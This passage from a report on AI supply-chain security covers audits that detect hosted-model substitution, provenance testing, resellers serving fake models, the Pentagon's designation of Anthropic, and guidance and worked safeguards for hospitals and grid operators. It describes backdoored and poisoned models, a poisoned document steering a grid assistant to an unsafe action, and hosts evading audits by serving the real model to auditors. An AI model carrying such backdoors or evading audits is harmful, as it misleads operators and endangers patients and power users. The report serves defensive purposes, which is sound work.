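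The researchers classed 26 services as honest from their documentation and a short test, and the audit's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each. A customer who audited the worst of these services every week could get three or four false alarms a year. The table shows how often the audit detected a host that replaced the model for 10% of requests. The researchers simulated these hosts by mixing real answers from the substitute models with answers from the advertised model.

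| Advertised model | Substitute | Detected with short answers | Detected with long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Smaller Qwen model | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Related Gemma model | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

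Each audit required at most 16 cents in API charges and eight minutes on a GPU. In Mei and colleagues' comparison on short answers, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test detected none of the 10% substitutions they tried, because it allowed for so many honest configurations that it was too lenient. Allowing for too few configurations causes false alarms. When Mei and colleagues left out settings that discourage repeated words, their own test wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's service in 26.9% of audits.

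The customer needs the model's weights to run the test, so it can't check a closed model such as Claude. Versions quantized to 4 bits nearly always passed when the answers were short. The test also flagged one host in 79% to 99% of audits because the host added its own instructions to every prompt, although it may well have been running the right model. The researchers didn't test a host that was trying to evade detection, for instance by always giving the real model to accounts that seem to be running audits.

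Other methods tell models apart by their typical behaviour. When asked for a random number, language models tend to favour certain numbers, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses these preferences to identify models from one-token answers. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools models choose in a given situation, and it distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions in its tests.

### Testing whether one model derives from another

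A provider may also present a fine-tuned copy of someone else's model as its own. If researchers find a backdoor in the original, customers of the copy need to know that they may be affected, and they may not be able to learn this from a bill of materials.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that uses only models' answers to check whether one model derives from another. The tester sends the same 3,000 random prompts to the service, the suspected parent and several unrelated control models, and records the first token of each answer. If the service's first tokens match the suspected parent's significantly more often than they match any control's, the test classifies the served model as derived from that parent.

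Nikolić and colleagues tried this test on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. It found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the relationships it reported were real. That accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random from a varied collection, fewer than 10% of the reported relationships were real, because unrelated models can resemble each other if, for example, both are medical. The researchers didn't test providers that deliberately disguise a model's origin.

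### What audits of real services found

The worst results come from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer them. The researchers identified 17 of these services, used in 187 research papers, and audited eight models on each of three popular services. Of the 24 combinations of model and service, 11 failed a test of the model's identity and another three differed substantially from the official model.

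Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical exam questions through Google's API but about 37% through the resellers. A hospital application built on one of these resellers could be far less accurate than its developers had measured. Zhang and colleagues caution that their identity test is probabilistic and doesn't establish intent, and that the results don't extend to the other 14 services.

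Lin and colleagues audited ten commercial gateways and found undisclosed model substitutions, inaccurate bills and lost context. To test for lost context, they told the model a preference early in a 25-turn conversation, changed it midway and asked for it at the end. A gateway that secretly drops older messages to save money tends to fail this test.

These audits suggest that a customer can avoid much of the risk of substitution by buying from the developer or from a host that documents where it sends requests. They don't measure how common substitution is among large cloud companies.

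### Why the other components fail silently

Even an honest, announced update can break a system, because developers fit other components to a particular model. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of a search index. An embedding model converts each document into a list of numbers, so that documents with similar meanings get similar numbers. The same model has to convert each user's question. If the provider replaces the model, the numbers for new questions no longer correspond to those stored for the documents. The search still returns documents, but they may be irrelevant, and the language model then writes a plausible answer from them.

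Adapters can fail in the same way, and so can prompts that rely on how the old model behaved, such as always putting the drug dose on the first line. If the new model puts the patient's weight there, the hospital's software could record the weight as the dose. The usual monitoring wouldn't reveal any of these failures, since it measures speed and error messages.

Cesarano and Monperrus propose two kinds of record. The first resembles a lockfile and lists the exact model, adapter, index, prompt and settings that the developers tested together, along with which components require which others. Software could then refuse to start an untested combination. The second labels every answer with the same version information. If a vendor changes its search index, safety filter and prompt within two weeks and the answers get worse, it can use these labels to check whether the decline began with the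 answers that used the new index. Cesarano and Monperrus write that mainstream serving software doesn't yet provide such labels.

For a hosted model, both records can contain only the version name the provider reports, and neither can restore a retired model. The vendor can still run a few hundred fixed test cases every day and investigate when the results change. It could also ask for a contract that guarantees a fixed version and enough notice to test the next one.

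### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A supplier's continuing influence over its model became a legal question in 2026, when the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the designation restricts the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. It later asked the department to promise not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human control, but the department wanted to be free to use the model for anything lawful.

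On 25 September 2026, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The government had argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and the majority accepted this argument, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion.

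On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says that the department did not give it the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress requires.

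In August, a federal court in California had ruled against the government on a parallel designation, which it found was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The September ruling was still in force in mid-November. Morse (2026) argued on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed similar rulings before.

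The government is right that whoever trains a model decides what it will refuse to do, and that whoever hosts it can change it later. But this is true of every supplier of a hosted model, so it doesn't by itself show that Anthropic is more dangerous than its competitors. Output tests can't settle the question, because they may detect a general change but would probably miss behaviour that appears only in rare military situations. If the customer ran a fixed copy on its own machines, the supplier couldn't change the model later, but anything the supplier had already trained into it would remain.

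The designation also created a problem for contractors that had built Pentagon systems around Claude, because prompts and tests fitted to one model may not work with another. A company that can't tolerate such an interruption should keep a second model tested and ready, preferably one whose weights it holds.

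## Hospitals and power networks: what critical industries require and what the methods supply

Hospitals and electricity networks can't stop working while somebody investigates a suspicious model, and people can be hurt if staff act on its wrong answers. Governments and industry bodies now tell these organisations to check their AI suppliers, but there is no tested method for several of the recommended checks. Buyers can still reduce the harm by limiting what the AI system controls, keeping a way to work without it and practising the switch to that backup.

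### What sets these users apart

An emergency department can't take its services offline for an evening when it suspects a malicious package, as a software company can, and a power network has to match supply with demand every second. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review by Australia's national science agency of research on AI in critical infrastructure, quotes a workshop report that energy and water companies have only "limited windows" for taking systems offline. Tests, updates and replacements all have to fit into those windows.

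Much of the equipment is also old. Some operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers, stays in service for decades. Several governments warn in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that older OT often lacks standard data formats and that AI may be too slow for it. An old controller may also be unable to verify a digital signature, so staff would have to check files on a newer machine before transferring them.

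Regulators approve a medical device in a particular configuration, and a significant change can require a new assessment. US law lets a manufacturer get certain future changes approved in advance, but only if it can describe them, which is difficult when the device relies on a hosted model that someone else updates. Pinning every component to an exact version suits this kind of approval well, but it delays security fixes.

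Finally, mistakes can cause physical harm, including mistakes by the security tools. A detector that wrongly blocks a web application annoys customers, but one that wrongly shuts down part of a power network may cause a blackout.

### What researchers assume and what operators have

Thapa and colleagues screened 250 sources and kept 226, then compared the conditions in which researchers test AI security with those in which operators work. Researchers typically run repeatable experiments offline, with the data and often the model available to them. Operators run mixed old and new equipment continuously and frequently can't inspect what their suppliers provide. The review finds this mismatch in five areas:

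- **Speed:** attackers can use AI immediately, while operators have to validate and approve each response.
- **Visibility:** many defences need the model or its training data, which the supplier may keep secret.
- **Scope:** experiments usually cover one system, while real systems share data, models and suppliers.
- **Oversight:** a person may be formally in charge of an AI system without having the time or information to overrule it.
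- **Capacity:** many defences assume expert staff and mature tools that operators don't have.

The visibility problem rules out several of the methods described earlier for users of hosted models, including Microsoft's backdoor scanner.

The review's most practical proposal is to judge a defence by the time from the start of an incident to its effective containment. Suppose a monitor flags a bad electricity forecast after 5 minutes. An operator takes 10 minutes to confirm the problem, a manager takes 15 to approve a change, and staff need 5 to switch to a backup. Containment takes 35 minutes. Instant detection would save only 5 of them, while giving the operator authority to switch without approval would save 15.

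Thapa and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical assistant that helps staff run an electricity grid. An attacker alters a document that the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. A tired operator accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. Other tools then reuse the wrong information, which puts stress on neighbouring systems and delays recovery.

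The scenario is plausible, but the evidence for its last part is thin. The researchers assigned 157 sources to new attack and defence capabilities and only 23 to the spread of failures between systems. They acknowledge that these numbers measure what people have published, not how often attacks or failures happen, and that sorting the sources required judgement. The review is therefore more useful as a list of conditions that a defence has to meet than as an estimate of risk.

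### What the eight-country guidance asks for

The joint guidance from NCSC New Zealand and agencies in seven other countries is the broadest official list of what buyers should do. It gives a question to ask about each risk, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?", followed by a list of protective measures. The table compares its main technical recommendations with the test results described in earlier sections.

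| Demand | Tested method behind it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use file formats and loaders that accept only weights | Yes | They stop most attacks that hide code in a weights file |
| Check hashes and signatures of data, models and software | Yes, for later changes | They can't reveal tampering before publication |
| Keep bills of materials for software and AI | Partly | They help to find a bad package, but entries on training data are often missing |
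| Scan models for malicious content | Partly | Scanners catch known malware and miss attacks designed to avoid them |
| Test performance and monitor inputs and outputs | Partly | This can reveal general changes but rarely a dormant backdoor |
| Rebuild a model from its components and compare hashes | Partly | It works for some quantized files but not for the training of large models |
| Prune, compress or fine-tune a model to disrupt hidden changes | Partly | Some backdoors survive |
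| Quarantine and scan outside data | No, for poisoning | Nobody has shown that scans reliably find well-written poison |
| Train several models on separate data and compare them | No | The guidance cites no results, and the test questions may never contain the trigger |

The guidance leaves each organisation to decide which measures come first. That is reasonable for a document covering everything from spam filters to language models, but it lists proven and speculative measures together. Blocking unsafe file formats takes an afternoon, yet a hospital with one security specialist could spend months comparing several models before doing it.

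Two of the recommendations are also too optimistic. The guidance suggests that users can build the final model from its published components and verify it with a checksum. For a large model, rounding differences normally prevent an exact match, even if the developer publishes all the data. The guidance also calls pruning, compression and fine-tuning effective ways to reduce the risk of malicious changes. But quantization is a form of compression, and the *Mind the Gap* attack takes effect only when somebody quantizes the model.

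The organisational demands need no new technology. Under the guidance, buyers should keep a register of approved model versions, prepare a response plan for AI supply chain incidents, and require suppliers to report vulnerabilities and incidents. Contracts could restrict the use of the buyer's data for training, let the buyer audit the supplier, and set requirements for continuity of service. A contract can also require the supplier to tell the hospital promptly about a backdoor and help it respond, though it can't prevent one. For hardware, the guidance recommends ordinary precautions such as signed firmware, verified boot and a separate network for managing the machines.

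### Whether buyers know what they have

According to the guidance, effective risk management "requires full visibility" of an organisation's AI systems and their supply chain. In the survey by Plexal and the Oxford centre, 78% reported limited or partial visibility, which suggests that few organisations meet this requirement. The survey also found that 28% said their organisation had changed vendors because of trust or compliance problems.

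Plexal and the Oxford centre attribute both percentages to workshop participants, but 17 people from 10 organisations attended the workshop, and no whole number out of 17 gives 78%. The figures do fit the 18 survey respondents, who came from 13 organisations, since 14 out of 18 is 78% and five out of 18 is 28%. Even if those 18 were a random sample, the true share with limited visibility could be between about 52% and 94%, and the share that had changed vendors between about 10% and 53%.

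The respondents were not a random sample either. People who answer a survey for a workshop on AI supply chains probably worry about the subject more than most. Some worked for the same organisation, and the listed organisations include the Oxford centre and technology suppliers such as Microsoft, Cisco and Fortinet, but no hospital or energy company. The survey shows that the problem exists in some well-informed organisations, but not how common it is in any industry.

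The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an American industry body, says in its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) that many healthcare organisations have incomplete or outdated lists of their vendors, and that vendors do not report some AI-specific risks.

### Sector guidance for hospitals and electricity companies

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide takes a hospital through a purchase in order, from deciding whether it needs AI for the task at all to evaluating vendors, agreeing on a contract and installing the product. This order makes sense because a hospital can demand information much more easily before it signs a contract than afterwards. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) lists the guide's main subjects as tracking the origin of data, making models auditable, finding other companies' components inside a product, and monitoring after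 installation.

Much of this depends on suppliers' cooperation. The guide's leaders say that vendors' security and the integrity of their models are hard to verify, and that components often come through several layers of subcontractors and open-source projects, according to HIPAA Journal. A hospital's direct supplier may therefore be unable to answer the hospital's questions. Healthcare Innovation's *Health-ISAC Report Warns Healthcare Leaders to Strengthen AI Supply Chain Oversight* describes a July 2026 report in which a health-sector security group also concludes that ordinary vendor checks are no longer enough. The council's guide is a set of best practices, so its recommendations don't bind anyone until a hospital writes them into a contract.

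Medical-device law goes further in some places. Since 2023, the United States has required manufacturers of new internet-capable devices to give the regulator a software bill of materials (SBOM). But an ordinary SBOM doesn't have to cover a model's training data.

For electricity, the main North American supplier rule is CIP-013, a mandatory reliability standard that predates the current generation of language models. It requires operators of the more important grid systems to have plans for supplier risks that cover suppliers' notification of incidents, disclosure of known vulnerabilities, control of suppliers' remote access, and checks that software and patches are genuine and unaltered. Signatures and hashes are well suited to those checks, but the standard doesn't require operators to find out how a supplier trained a model.

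CIP-013 applies to computer systems whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes, so it may not cover every AI system that influences the grid. For example, it may not cover a model that forecasts the next day's demand, even though a bad forecast could leave the operator short of power. The EU's broader NIS2 directive requires many hospitals and energy companies to manage the security risks from their direct suppliers, but does not prescribe a method.

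### What EU law requires, and when

Two EU laws put more of the work on suppliers. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected equipment sold in the EU, and the AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Both are in force, but only some of their provisions apply so far.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents (Cyber Resilience Act) |
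| December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, including safety components in electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, including many medical devices (AI Act) |

According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), the reporting duty already requires a manufacturer to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about an exploited vulnerability or severe incident, and an assessment within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour report for an incident. Organisations that maintain open-source software for commercial products have similar duties, to the extent that they take part in development. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA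 Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reports that the platform was running by 14 September.

These rules fit an attack like the one on LiteLLM, where the malware was obvious once found, better than they fit data poisoning. Brombach (2026), in *CRA Reporting*, quotes the legal definition of an exploited vulnerability, which requires "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has abused it. A developer who only suspects that 250 documents in its training data were poisoned may not have to report it. The act also excludes medical devices that fall under the EU's device regulations, though it covers much of the other software a hospital buys.

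The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take appropriate measures against poisoning, the manipulation of training data and pre-trained components. But it doesn't specify which measures are sufficient, and the technical standards meant to do so are late. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The rest were still in development.

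The missing standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, which had been due in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. The amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Standards alone won't solve the problem, because a developer can filter its data as a standard requires and still miss some poisoned documents.

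The status of medical devices under the AI Act could still change. In May, negotiators agreed that AI medical devices would remain subject to both the AI Act and the device regulations, and the law firm Taylor Wessing then called the question "settled". However, DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* describes a separate proposal that would remove them from the AI Act's high-risk rules. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), Germany's association of testing organisations was still warning against this change in September. A hospital buying a device now would do better to write its security requirements into the contract than to wait for August 2028.

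### Two purchases

Suppose a hospital wants a tool that looks for signs of lung cancer in chest scans and drafts a report for the radiologist. The tool's manufacturer sends each scan to a model on another company's servers. A second buyer, an electricity network operator, wants a model that forecasts the next day's demand, and plans to run it on its own machines. The table shows what each buyer can find out.

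| Question | Diagnostic tool with a hosted model | Forecasting model on site |
|---|---|---|
| Is it accurate on our own data? | Can verify, using past scans with known diagnoses | Can verify, using past demand |
| Is it the model we approved? | Can only test its answers and read the version name the service reports | Can verify, from the signature and hashes |
| Can it change without our knowledge? | Yes, though regular tests may reveal it | No, if the operator controls all updates |
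| Does it use a package with known malware? | Must trust the manufacturer's list | Can verify, by checking the installed packages |
| Where does our data go? | Must mostly trust the manufacturer and the provider | Can verify, by blocking and recording outgoing connections |
| Was the training data poisoned? | Must trust the developer | Must trust the developer |
| Do the weights contain a backdoor? | Must trust the developer, because the hospital has no weights to search | Must mostly trust the developer, since a clean scan is weak evidence |
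| Does the hardware work as described? | Must trust the provider and the chip maker | Must trust the chip maker |

The provider could use a TEE to show the hospital's supplier which program is handling the scans, but the hospital would still depend on the provider's staff and buildings. The power network operator can answer more of these questions itself, but not those about what happened before delivery.

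### Limiting the harm from the diagnostic tool

The hospital can start by saving 50 scans in which the tool correctly found cancer when the hospital approved it. It removes the patients' names and runs the scans through the tool every day. If the provider changes the model and the tool now misses one in ten of the cancers it used to find, the chance that at least one of the 50 results changes is about 99.5% (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). If it misses only one in a hundred, such as those imaged by one unusual type of scanner, the chance falls to about 40%. A backdoor with a secret trigger would probably not affect any of the saved scans.

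Since tests can miss such problems, the hospital should limit what the tool decides. The tool could move urgent scans up the waiting list but never remove one, and a radiologist would read every scan and could still find a cancer that the tool missed. This protection weakens if radiologists come to rely on the tool. Thapa and colleagues identify this tendency, called automation bias, as a common way for human control to fail. Radiologists could record their own opinion before they see the tool's, but this would use some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

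The hospital also has to be able to work without the tool. Suppose the hospital has 200 scans to read each day and 14 hours of radiologists' time. A scan takes 4 minutes to read with a drafted report and 6 minutes without one. With the tool, the work takes a little over 13 hours. Without it, the radiologists can read only 140 scans a day, leaving a backlog of 300 after five days. The fallback plan therefore needs a rule for which patients come first, an arrangement for extra readers, perhaps at another hospital, and radiologists who still regularly read scans unaided.

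A second supplier could shorten the disruption if its tool has regulatory approval for the same use and the hospital has already tested it. But tools from different brands may rely on the same hosted model, and then one outage or bad update would stop both. The hospital should ask each manufacturer which model its tool uses and who hosts it. If neither will say, the hospital can't assume that the second tool is an independent backup.

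Recovery means restoring the service and finding the patients who may have had a wrong result. If a daily test reveals a change, the hospital may have to re-read one day's 200 scans, but with a monthly test it could have to re-read 6,000. The tool should store the model version and date with every result, and staff should practise producing a list of affected patients from those records. The exercise should include a call to the manufacturer to find out whether anybody there can restore the earlier model, which is impossible if the provider has retired it.

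### Limiting the harm from the electricity forecast

The network operator can verify the files before installation, keep an approved copy offline and disconnect the model's server from the internet. The model still needs weather data, which an approved machine can fetch and pass on in a fixed format. These measures would not stop a backdoor that makes the model underestimate demand on a certain date, but ordinary software can limit its effect.

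Suppose the operator also has a simple forecast, based on last week's demand and the expected temperature, that is never more than 4% wrong in normal conditions. A separate program rejects any AI forecast that differs from the simple one by more than 5%. If the true demand is 10,000 megawatts, the simple forecast could be as low as 9,600. The program would then accept an AI forecast as low as 9,120 megawatts, which would leave a shortage of 880. An operator with 1,000 megawatts of reserve power could cover this without cutting power to anyone.

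This limit holds whatever is wrong with the model, as long as the attacker can't also change the simple forecast or the program that compares the two. However, the AI model is probably most valuable on unusual days, such as during a sudden cold spell, when the program is most likely to reject a correct forecast. An experienced operator should therefore review each rejection. The reserve may also be too small if a power station fails on the same day, or if neighbouring networks use the same model and run short at the same time.

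Thapa and colleagues call this approach bounded deployment and recommend it as the default for high-risk uses. It means restricting an AI system's permissions and connections, requiring human approval for important actions, and making those actions reversible. The forecasting model fits this approach easily because the operator has hours to check a forecast for the next day. Automatic protection equipment has to react in a fraction of a second, too fast for a person to approve anything, so fixed rules have to set the limits in advance.

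The simple forecast is also the manual fallback, and running it every day keeps it ready. A second AI supplier would add some protection if its model were trained on different data. But two models that receive the same weather data will both be wrong if an attacker alters it, so the operator should also check that data against a second weather service or its own instruments.

In a recovery exercise, staff would disconnect the model without warning, produce the next day's forecast by the simple method, then reinstall the approved copy and verify its hashes. They should time each step and compare the total with the deadline for ordering power. Staff may find that the offline copy lacks a package the current software needs, or that only one employee knows how to run the simple forecast. The operator can easily fix either problem during a planned exercise, but might not be able to in the hours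 before a winter peak in demand.
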